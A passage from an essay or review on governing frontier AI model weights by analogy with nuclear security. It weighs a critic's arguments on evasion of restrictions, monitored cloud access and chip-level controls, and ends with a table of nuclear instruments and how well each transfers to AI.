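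His evidence shows that people evade restrictions. It includes a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But an office worker who secretly uses a chatbot to tidy up a report is a different problem from a terrorist with an unrestricted model. Gomes doesn't show that evasion causes more harm than the restriction prevents. A rule may also be worthwhile if it stops the many people who won't make much effort to evade it.

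The argument is weak against protecting models that companies already keep private, because better security doesn't take access away from lawful users. It is much stronger where a high grade would stop a developer from publishing a model. A government that blocked publication could offer cheap access through a monitored cloud service. Gomes thinks this would keep more users where someone can audit them, though people determined to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere. The NPT similarly promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

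He prefers to let the weights circulate and put the controls in the chips, which could verify what they are running. That would keep the benefits of openness, but chips already in use lack such controls. The controls would also let whoever runs them see what people do on their own machines.

### Instruments and obstacles

The same obstacle can ruin one nuclear instrument and barely affect another.

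| Nuclear instrument | What obstructs it for AI | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Threat statement written by the state | Attackers' tools change quickly, and some attackers are paying customers | The state can name the attackers without settling how much harm AI could do |
| Categories with fixed limits | Experts disagree about the danger, abilities change, and similar models become public | Grades that a regulator can raise or lower at short notice |
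| Approval before work starts | A delay can cost a company its lead, and foreign developers need no approval | One deadline for all domestic developers |
| Limits on access, and vetting | Customers and outside researchers need to use the model | Strict limits on who can copy the weights |
| Detection, delay and response | Nobody can recall a finished copy | Stopping the transfer before the whole file has left |
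| Accounting and recovery | A theft leaves the stock unchanged, and police can't know whether they have seized every copy | Records of who read the file and how much data left |
| Incident reports | Companies don't want rivals to learn of their failures | Confidential reports to the regulator |
| Inspections and mock attacks | Stolen and published copies can run anywhere | Visits to the large data centres that train and serve frontier models |
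| Export conditions | Smugglers move chips, and anyone can download published weights | Security conditions for large, visible data centres |
| International guidance | Governments disagree about the danger and revise texts slowly | Advice that lets each country keep its own models |
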